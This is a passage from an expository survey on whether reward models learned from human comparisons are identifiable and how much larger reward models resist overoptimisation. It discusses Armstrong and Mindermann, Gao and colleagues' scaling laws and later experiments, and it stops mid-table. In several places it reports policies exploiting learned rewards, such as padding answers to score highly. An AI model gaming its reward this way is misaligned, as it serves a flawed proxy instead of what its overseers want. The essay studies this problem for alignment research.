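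The threefold difference in scale between the features has become a ninefold difference between the weights, because a larger feature makes its head weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. It also isn't enough for a base model to slightly favour the right feature. If it represented accuracy at 1.5 times the scale of length, the weights would be about 1.38 for accuracy and 0.62 for length, and the long wrong answer would still win by 1.85 to 1.38.

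The survey *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* sorts reward model failures into misspecification, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation. Only misgeneralisation occurs here. The reward class contains the true reward, the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

### Which data would settle it

More comparisons of the same kind would push the head along the same line. *Direction Matters* (2020) describes the general result for linear regression. Gradient descent can't move in a direction at right angles to all the data, so it ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss has the same form, and the result carries over to a linear head. If the head starts from random weights, any part of them at right angles to the data survives any amount of training.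 In the example, that part adds some amount to the weight on accuracy and subtracts the same amount from the weight on length. This is one way reward models trained with different random seeds can disagree on new outputs.

Developers often fine-tune the whole network, so the features change during training and the closest-fit rule no longer holds exactly. A different optimiser or a longer run could then produce a different reward. But rewards that give the comparisons the same probabilities still have the same loss under any training method, so the tie remains.

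Comparisons of answers that differ in accuracy but have the same length would distinguish the two rewards. When one answer scores 1 higher on accuracy, base model A's reward predicts that annotators will prefer it 86 per cent of the time, while B's predicts 55 per cent. About thirty labelled pairs would usually be enough to tell which prediction is closer. If annotators prefer the more accurate answer 88 per cent of the time, then w_a is 2, and w_l is 0 because the two weights add up to 2. Training on both kinds of pairs would then lead to weights of (2, 0) from either base model, and the scale of the features would affect only how long training takes.

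*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) builds pairs of this type to test reward models. It strengthens one feature of a response and preserves the rest, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead reweights existing comparisons. It estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's loss on different parts of RM-Bench. It then calculates weights that should reduce the model's reliance on surface cues and retrains the model with them. This can help when the cue and the quality of the answer favor different responses in some pairs. It would not help in the two-feature example, where both features favor the same response in every pair.

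Real preference data are rarely so uniform, because accurate answers are sometimes short. Even a few such pairs make the true reward identifiable in principle, but they may have little influence on training or on the test score. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports learned rewards that had minimal test error but still led to poor policies on several benchmarks. Irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the preferences made the problem worse, and optimisation drove the policies towards unfamiliar states where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

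### When no behaviour would settle it

In the two-feature example, a better choice of comparisons solves the problem. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that would remain even if a learner knew what a person would do in every situation. It arises because people make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on a reward R, which represents what they want, and on what the paper calls a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

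For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always follows that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. A learner meant to serve the person also has no safe policy, because whatever policy it adopts, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its shortfall from the best policy at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

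The usual remedy for too many explanations is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows π out of habit.
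- The person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and does so perfectly.
- The person wants only to avoid doing what π prescribes, and fails every time.

If an explanation fits the behaviour, applying its planner to its reward produces π. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd explanations, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation that fits.

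A further result, more awkward for reward learning, is that if the pair (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R). Here −p is the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues a goal competently from one who wants the opposite and keeps failing to get it.

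Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate such a reversal with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites within this one hand, and both lead her to call.

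The theorem depends on a "reasonable" programming language, one in which these constructions take little code. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", and it is easy to rig a language so that the true explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that biases are intricate, that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple formula for separating wants from errors. The conjecture could be false, because the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might work by applying their real planner to their real wants. The true explanation would then be among the simplest. But it would still be about as simple as its opposite, since the result about opposites doesn't depend on the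 conjecture.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. One could also explain the history of the universe with a single law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists don't give up on finding better laws. An absurd explanation of Alice predicts her observed policy as well as the true one, so for many predictions the choice between them hardly matters. It does matter in reward learning, which takes the reward out of the explanation and gives it to a more capable planner.

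Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the result still hold if the measure also counts a program's running time. Penalising only complex rewards favours the explanation that the person wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three absurd explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that variants which divide the complexity more evenly between the two would meet the requirement.

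Training on comparisons avoids the worst of this by assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula is a planner that chooses the better response more often than the worse one, so it excludes the reversed reward. A smaller version of the problem remains. Suppose annotators compare answers that differ in only one feature at a time, and their choices imply weights of 1.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on length. The comparisons fully identify how these annotators choose, but not whether they want longer answers or mistake length for effort. If they want longer answers, the right weights are (1.5, 0.5), and if they are making a mistake, the weight on length should be zero. Settling this requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which specifies which parts of behaviour express a preference and which are errors. It can't come from observing behaviour alone.

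### Whether human text supplies the missing assumption

A prior learned from text favours what people tend to write, which isn't the same as what is simple, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. If predicting text teaches a network what people want, as the optimists argue, it might also teach the normative assumptions people share.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, explains why text isn't enough if a learner treats it as just more behaviour. One of the simplest explanations of that behaviour is that people are always rational and write whatever serves their purposes, like a dishonest politician giving a speech. A learner that adopted this explanation would predict every psychology paper without taking any of them as information about human error. A few labelled examples of preferences and biases might give the learner a rough idea of what a preference is, which would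 let it interpret the rest of the text as people intended.

Armstrong also describes a pessimistic case in which the examples don't generalise. Some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay, is formally close to having a taste for something. A learner could sort all the labelled examples correctly and still misclassify cases slightly different from them. Greater intelligence wouldn't help if the examples didn't determine the boundary between biases and preferences.

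Language models have since given the hopeful case some support. They can usually infer that a chess champion playing for a large prize wants to win, and that the same champion may not when playing his young daughter. To do this, they must have learned assumptions about motives that behaviour alone doesn't supply. But familiar situations like these are the easiest test, because people have written about so many of them.

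So a prior learned from text can get around the theorem by bringing in normative assumptions from outside, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. The theorem doesn't determine which assumptions end up in the reward. A network that predicts text well has to model both readers who are impressed by length and critics who complain about padding. Fine-tuning on comparisons determines how much each contributes to the reward, but if the comparisons fit both, the result again depends on the base model.

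Optimists may answer that adding text as a second source of data reduces the overall ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave strictly less ambiguity than either one alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. But their framework treats each source as a known function of the true reward. The Bradley–Terry model supplies this function for comparisons. Nobody knows the function for text, and Li and colleagues' assumption that writers are noisy experts is only one guess.

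### The reply that every inference needs a prior

The sceptics' argument seems to apply to far more than reward models. Any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about the next case, so everyone who learns from experience relies on something beyond the data, a prior. Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century, and the no-free-lunch theorems are a formal version of it in machine learning. One of them shows that every learning method gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling examples as positive or negative. Image classifiers and weather forecasts are worth having even though they rely on priors, so on this view that reliance is not a fatal flaw, and a good prior is part of the solution.

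The no free lunch theorem treats all labellings as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that training examples provide no evidence about other examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this assumption and proposes a prior that favours simple labellings instead. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real data and neural networks are both biased towards simplicity. They rearranged tables of data, such as records for predicting airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks generalised well enough that the researchers could prove useful limits on their error. GPT-3 also favoured simple number sequences, and larger versions favoured them more strongly.

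The reply is right that a reward model's dependence on a prior is no objection in itself. But a preference for simplicity can favour the wrong reward. Counting the words in an answer takes one line of code, whereas checking its accuracy takes knowledge of the world, so a general preference for simple functions would favour base model B's reward over A's. Pretraining can reverse this by making accuracy easy to read from the network's features, but the reversal then comes from what the network learned from text, not from a general preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish their subject, whether a learner can solve a given problem, from failures on test examples unlike the training data, which are the sceptics' main concern.

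Gustafson shows more exactly when a prior helps by comparing the investigator's prior with how often each possible truth actually occurs. Averaged over those truths, the error is smallest when the two match, and no other method of estimation can do better. In the HIV example, an investigator gives equal weight to the view that the missing results resemble the others and the view that they may not. With unlimited data, this hedge reduces the typical error by 16 per cent, compared with never making the assumption, if the first view is right half the time, but increases it by 12 per cent if that view is never right.

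A good prior can therefore help a lot even when the data can't confirm it, but more data of the same kind won't repair the harm from a bad one. With an image classifier, engineers can test the prior by collecting labels for new images. They can do the same for a reward model where people can judge the outputs. For outputs that nobody thought to check or that people can't judge reliably, engineers have to trust the prior. Policy training can make these outputs more common, because it searches for whatever scores highest. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* points out that a low training loss guarantees an accurate reward only where the training data have good coverage.

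### Telling moved ambiguity from reduced ambiguity

Identifiability depends on the data and the reward class, so in the strict sense a prior can't improve it. In the two-feature example, the same rewards fit the comparisons whichever base model the developer uses. Pretraining can still reduce the error of the reward that training returns. In this practical sense, pretraining reduces the ambiguity if the returned reward is reliably close to the truth on outputs where the fitting rewards disagree. It only moves the ambiguity to the choice of base model if the returned reward depends on that choice and nobody can tell beforehand which base model to trust. Many cases fall in between, and base models may also share a mistake.

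In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these possibilities, using sentence classifiers. They trained language models on labels that fitted two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They then tested the models on sentences for which the rules gave opposite answers, across 20 such tasks. The models were versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, along with the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion.

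Most of the models could learn either rule when the labels were unambiguous, so they represented both features. When the labels fitted both rules, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the superficial one. Only the public model favoured the grammatical rule, and it still chose the superficial one much of the time. A network can therefore represent the intended concept long before fine-tuning tends to select it, which weakens the elicitation hypothesis's inference from what a model represents to what reward it learns.

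Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with sentences that fitted only the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words switched to the grammatical rule when this share was between 0.3 and 1 per cent. The 1-billion-word model needed between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, and the 1-million-word model never switched completely. On one task, the public model needed 10 such sentences in 10,000.

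These results support both sides. The same ambiguous labels led to different rules depending on pretraining, as the sceptics' third step requires. But the rules consistently shifted towards the intended one, and more pretraining meant that fewer extra labels were needed, so pretraining did reduce the ambiguity for these tasks. The preference for the intended rule was still uneven. Most models readily ignored sentence length but strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters to a grammatical one. The models are also tiny by current standards, and text provides much more direct evidence about grammar than about which of two answers someone ought to want.

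The same design would work for reward models. Developers would train several base models on comparisons in which two features always vary together, then test the resulting reward models on pairs that separate the features. If pretraining reduces the ambiguity, the reward models should predict the labels on the separating pairs before training on any of them, and better base models should make those predictions more accurate and reduce the number of extra labels needed to correct the remaining errors. If pretraining only moves the ambiguity, reward models that are equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs should rank the separating pairs differently, and their accuracy on those pairs should not steadily improve with better base models.

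*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed in their values after training on the same preferences, and that more preference data narrowed the gap but didn't always close it. More data wouldn't narrow a gap between reward functions that fit all such comparisons equally well, so at least some of the gap was a difference that more comparisons could reduce, though only slowly.

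Developers also need labels for the separating pairs from people whose judgement they have independent reasons to trust, because a reward model can learn annotators' mistakes along with their preferences.

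## Whether larger reward models withstand more optimisation

If pretraining leads a reward model to the right reward, a larger reward model built on a better base model should stay accurate for longer as developers optimise a policy for high scores. Overoptimisation means optimising so far that the true reward levels off or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The claim that scale delays overoptimisation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), and several later tests copy its design.

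### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because they would have to score the policy's responses repeatedly as it moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They defined its score as the true reward and called it the gold reward. The proxy reward is the score from a second model trained to imitate this gold model.

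They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from a policy and always labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held out a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold reward throughout.

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, so a larger n means more optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both methods, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.

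One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 responses and an answer about a tornado from 100. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 responses the gold reward was back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose smoothly, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

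### How far the peak moves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the starting policy have a gold reward of zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain from optimisation, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down afterwards. (This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when tested up to n = 60,000.

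The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold reward there is α²/(4β). If α stays the same, halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold reward there. The table shows this for two imaginary reward models with α = 0.6.

| | β = 0.15 | β = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 16 |
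| Responses to choose from, n | about 150 | about 24 million |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.6 | 1.2 |

At d = 4, where the second reward model peaks, the first has lost its entire gain. But reaching d = 4 takes 24 million responses per prompt, which hardly anyone would draw, so it is more useful to compare the two at a smaller n. With 150 responses, the gold reward is 0.6 with the first reward model and 0.9 with the second.

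The reinforcement learning curve is more sensitive to β. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β · e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.6 again, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4 and raises the gold reward there from 0.82 to 1.48. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy.

In the experiments, each tenfold increase in the proxies' parameters lowered β by a roughly constant amount. α also changed smoothly with size for best-of-n, but a single value fitted all the proxies for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models trained on the same comparisons therefore withstood more optimisation, as the optimists predict, though the β term never disappeared.

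The largest proxies did best, even though the largest had a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest and learned from the same 90,000 comparisons. This is evidence against a strict trade-off in which a richer reward class always overfits more. The experiment doesn't show how much pretraining contributed, because every proxy started from a pretrained network and there was no untrained one of the same size for comparison.

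### Which errors shrink

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above the mean on the proxy is then expected to score only 1 above the mean on the gold reward, because noise accounts for half of its apparent advantage. Stronger selection still raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises the proxy. They interpret α as reflecting this kind of error.

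Noise of this kind never makes the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in training, so the proxy learns to reward length, even in answers that are far too long. On this reading, the lower β of larger reward models means that they are more robust under distribution shift.

Strictly speaking, unlimited comparisons would identify everything that matters in the best-of-n experiment, unlike in the similar two-feature example of accuracy and length, where no amount of data could separate the two rewards. The comparisons and best-of-n both draw on the policy's own responses, so any response best-of-n can pick could also have appeared in a comparison. With unlimited comparisons, every pair of possible responses to a prompt would eventually get a correct label. Those labels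 would determine the order of the responses, which is all best-of-n uses. The errors therefore come from having too few comparisons, or from a proxy too small to represent the gold reward.

The difference is less sharp in practice. A response that the policy gives once in 60,000 attempts will almost certainly be missing from 90,000 comparisons spread over many prompts. The proxy has to extrapolate to such a response, much as it would if the comparisons could never include it. Scale may help with that extrapolation, but so would more comparisons of the same kind.

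Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the number of comparisons in the training data. More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold they all improved, and larger models generally improved faster, but they did not need many fewer comparisons to reach it.

Extra passes over the same data barely improved the proxies, but new data helped more. Averaged over model sizes, the held-out loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over them, and 0.655 after training on 8,000 distinct comparisons. Guessing would give 0.693.

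The shared threshold counts against the optimists' view. If larger base models already represent what people want and the labels only have to identify it, larger models should need fewer labels before they start learning. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be a quirk of the setup.

They also proposed that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Their evidence, from best-of-n with n = 1,000, supports this only weakly. If the proposal is right, scale helps by lowering the held-out loss, which more data could also do. The optimists also need better pretraining to lead to a better choice among rewards that fit the comparisons equally well. If it did, the larger of two reward models with the same held-out loss should withstand more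 optimisation.

### Errors that the gold model shares

Gao and colleagues built every model in the experiment, including the gold model, from the GPT-3 series. If pretraining biased the whole series towards some irrelevant feature, the gold model would probably have that bias too. A proxy with the same bias would then match the gold reward and look accurate, because the experiment detects a proxy's errors only where they differ from the gold model's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings.

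Of 30,000 responses to the riddle, for example, the proxy selected one that describes a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model gave this response a reward of 0.55, higher than its score for "A sponge", the usual answer, so the selection was an improvement by the experiment's own standard.

The sceptics' argument is about this kind of error. In the two-feature example, suppose the gold model and the proxy both came from a base model that represents length at a larger scale than accuracy. Suppose also that the gold model learned from people who care only about accuracy, but whose comparisons never separated accuracy from length. Both models would then reward length. A policy that wrote ever longer answers would earn a rising gold reward, and the researchers would conclude that the proxy had resisted optimisation.

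A proxy with 3 billion parameters resembles the 6-billion-parameter gold model more closely than one with 3 million does, both in capacity and in what it learned from pretraining. Some of the fall in β could therefore occur because larger proxies are more like this particular gold model, including in the mistakes they make. Using a gold reward from a different family of models, or from people, would reduce this problem.

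### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model from a different family. Their main question was how far optimisation can go with a given number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, the gain in gold reward is at most

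σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses and p is the chance that a given response is suitable for a given prompt. Ignoring constants, the limit is of order √min(log M, K).

The proof combines two limits, the first of which depends on K. A policy chosen without information about the rewards gets the average reward, whichever responses it favours. To do better, a policy must favour high-reward responses, which moves it away from the uninformed policy. An inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimising this over t gives a limit of σ√(2K).

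The second limit concerns M. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The best estimate of any other response's reward is still the average, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At most, the policy can find the best compared response. The highest of N independent draws from a normal distribution is on average at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which is why the bound includes the logarithm of M.

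This ceiling rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, it is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37 per cent. Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of choosing comparisons that gets within a constant factor of the ceiling, and the same order holds when the labels are noisy. They advise developers to let K grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

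The bound assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. Knowing that one answer is good then doesn't help predict whether another is, even if the two differ only by a comma. A lookup table would do as well as any network, and pretraining couldn't help, because it helps only by relating responses to one another. If rewards were instead a weighted sum of 200 known features, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to estimate the weights well. The proxy could then score responses that nobody had compared, and the gain could keep rising with K long after further comparisons had stopped helping. The bound therefore doesn't show that pretrained reward models are subject to this ceiling.

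The experiments are more informative than the theorem here. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n.

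Almost none of those test responses can have appeared in training, so under the theoretical model the proxies should have gained almost nothing from them. They did gain, so they must have generalised between responses in a way that the model rules out. The theory could still fit this result if each "response" stood for a broad type of response whose value the proxy has to learn. But then the network determines the types, so pretraining matters again.

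The formula fits the data well. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noise-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold reward. A curve in √M explained 80 per cent and a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the square root makes little difference for this proxy. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve describes the value of more varied prompts as much as that of more comparisons.

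For the larger proxies, the same form explained 98.9 per cent of the variation at 1.7 billion parameters and 97.2 per cent at 4 billion. These figures measure only how closely the points follow the curve. Because each proxy had its own a and b, a larger proxy could reach twice the gold reward at every M and the fit would be just as good. The analysis of proxy size compares these fits, not the heights of the peaks, so it leaves open whether larger proxies withstand more optimisation. It does suggest that more comparisons bring diminishing returns at all three sizes.

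### Larger models, other data and human judges

An earlier follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), studied direct alignment methods, which train without a separate reward model. These methods adjust the policy to fit the comparisons, and a reward can be calculated from how the policy's probabilities change. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The success rate followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning, rising and then falling with distance. The 1-billion-parameter model started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to this decline. Smaller models also relied more on the length of a summary. But the same network is both policy and reward model, so the experiment can't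 separate the effect of a larger reward model from that of a larger policy.

More recent work on images and video uses larger reward models, with mixed results. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for generated video on human labels and tested them on videos from other generators. The table gives their percentage accuracy on those unfamiliar videos, and the average margin by which they scored good videos above bad ones.

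| Parameters | Physical realism, accuracy | Physical realism, margin | Match to the prompt, accuracy | Match to the prompt, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.65 | 2.95 | 58.45 | 0.33 |
| 8 billion | 81.43 | 5.51 | 63.46 | 0.92 |
| 14 billion | 81.71 | 5.19 | 65.29 | 0.71 |

Lian and colleagues conclude that the gains fade after 8 billion parameters. They suggest that the largest model may be overfitting because it has too little data, and cite its smaller margins as a sign of this. But going from 1 to 8 billion parameters is three doublings, while going from 8 to 14 billion is less than one. Per doubling, the gain in accuracy on physical realism fell from about 1.3 points to 0.3, but the gain on matching the prompt rose from about 1.7 points to 2.3. Smaller margins also aren't necessarily worse, since an overconfident reward model has margins that are too large. These tests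 use fixed videos, so they don't show how each size holds up when a generator optimises against it.

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran that optimisation with reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters. People then scored the resulting images on whether they contained what the prompt had asked for. The image generator Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 before the optimisation, 74.9 after it with the smallest reward model, 81.6 with the 8-billion-parameter one and 84.8 with the largest. A second generator, FLUX.1-dev, went from 67.0 to 70.7 with the smallest reward model but only to 73.6 with the largest.

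People did the judging, so an error that the reward models inherited from pretraining couldn't also distort the score. This makes the result more convincing than one that relies on a related gold model, at least for something as easy to check as whether an image matches its prompt. Wu and colleagues also claim that their large reward models resist overoptimisation, because the rewards stayed varied late in training, whereas with small reward models the variation nearly disappeared. This suggests the generator kept producing different kinds of image, but it doesn't show at what point quality would start to fall.

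*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the newest direct test for language. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. A gold model with 32 billion parameters learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories, then labelled more such stories to train the reward models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each reward model was then used to train a policy by comparing new pairs of the policy's own stories at every step.

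Among judges that answered without reasoning first, larger ones produced much better policies. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, based on the gold model's choices. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a judge of the same size, 1,549 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with the 14-billion-parameter one. At those peaks, the gold model would prefer a story from the policy trained with the largest judge to one from the policy trained with the smallest about 79 per cent of the time. Among judges that reasoned first, the trend was less steady, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the largest.

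This experiment comes closer to testing identification than the original did, because the judges learned only from stories by people and then had to judge stories by a machine. More comparisons of the human stories might never have settled how to rank the machine's. But the gold model had also learned only from human stories, and it and all the judges were Qwen3 models. The results show that larger Qwen3 models extrapolate more like a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which doesn't necessarily mean that they extrapolate correctly.

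There are signs that the gold reward had stopped tracking the quality of the writing. In one run with a highly rated policy, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues suggest that some of their results may arise because judges revert to their base model's preferences when the stories are unlike those they were trained on, though this explanation is untested. If the gold model does the same, the experiment would count a judge's reversion to those preferences as agreement with the truth.

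They also found evidence against the idea that held-out loss predicts robustness. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on held-out human stories at every size, but the policies trained with them had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Among snapshots of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the one with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent. Accuracy and loss are different measures, and the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Still, the snapshots had the same base model and size, so something other than scale changed how well they withstood optimisation.

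Results from published reward models also show that size is only one factor. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of responses in which one exploits a known weakness of reward models. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of weakness. The models came from different developers and learned from different comparisons, so this result doesn't contradict the trend within a single family. But a developer can't assume that the larger of two available reward models is safer to optimise against.

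Policies are growing too, and a better policy might find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), an overview, lists larger reward models among the things that reduce overoptimisation, but also notes that more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Raychev and colleagues, using a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, found that a policy of the same size peaked after about 320 training steps and one twice as large after about 130. The second result is measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the two don't strictly conflict. Gains from a larger reward model could still disappear if the policy grows with it.

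### What scale buys

There is good evidence that scale reduces error from limited data. With a fixed set of comparisons, larger reward models usually led to better policies, and Wu and colleagues found the same with human judges. Part of the benefit comes from greater expressiveness, since a network with 3 million parameters probably can't represent the gold reward however many comparisons it is trained on. The rest is what the optimists predict in their arguments about overfitting.

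Scale cannot make a reward model strictly identifiable, and neither can a prior. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a minimal example with three responses. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with either. However many parameters the model has, a policy that splits its choices evenly between the first two fits these data as well as possible, and so does one that always gives the third.

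Scale could still lead training to a better choice among the rewards that fit the data. The finding that smaller models rely more on length is some evidence for this, as is one result from Wu and colleagues. Their reward models' accuracy on images from outside the training data rose from 69.1 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 71.9 at 8 billion and 80.9 at 26 billion. But accuracy on the familiar images also rose, from 64.7 to 78.4 per cent, so the largest model may just have learned more from the same labels.

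To separate the two benefits, researchers would need reward models of different sizes with the same held-out loss, which they could get by training the smaller ones on more comparisons. They would then optimise a policy against each model and have people judge the results. If the larger models still withstood more optimisation, lower error on familiar comparisons couldn't explain it. Gao and colleagues came close to this test by comparing models at equal held-out loss, but they used a related gold model instead of human judges. They found weak evidence that size brings no such advantage.

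## Whether reward models trained on the same preferences agree on new outputs

Researchers can test whether reward models agree without using a gold reward as a stand-in for the truth. They train several models on the same comparisons, confirm that the models are equally accurate on held-out pairs, and then have them score new kinds of output. If the models disagree, at least one of them has an error that held-out accuracy did not reveal.

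Underspecification means that models that score alike on held-out data behave differently under distribution shift, when the outputs a reward model has to score differ from those in its training data. It is a looser idea than non-identifiability, because reward models that disagree after 20,000 comparisons might agree after 20 million.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 225 reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five versions at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample each version read from the same collection of web text. The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, with different seeds, on each of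 three tasks: picking the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, picking the more helpful reply in a conversation, and judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

On held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. To test them on new outputs, Eisenstein and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt from a policy and checked how often two reward models gave their highest score to the same response. Random choices would agree 6 per cent of the time.

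| Task and parameters | Held-out accuracy, % | Same choice, same pretraining seed, % | Same choice, different pretraining seeds, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8 | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3 | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Helpful replies, 220 million | 66.7 | 62.0 | 40.6 |
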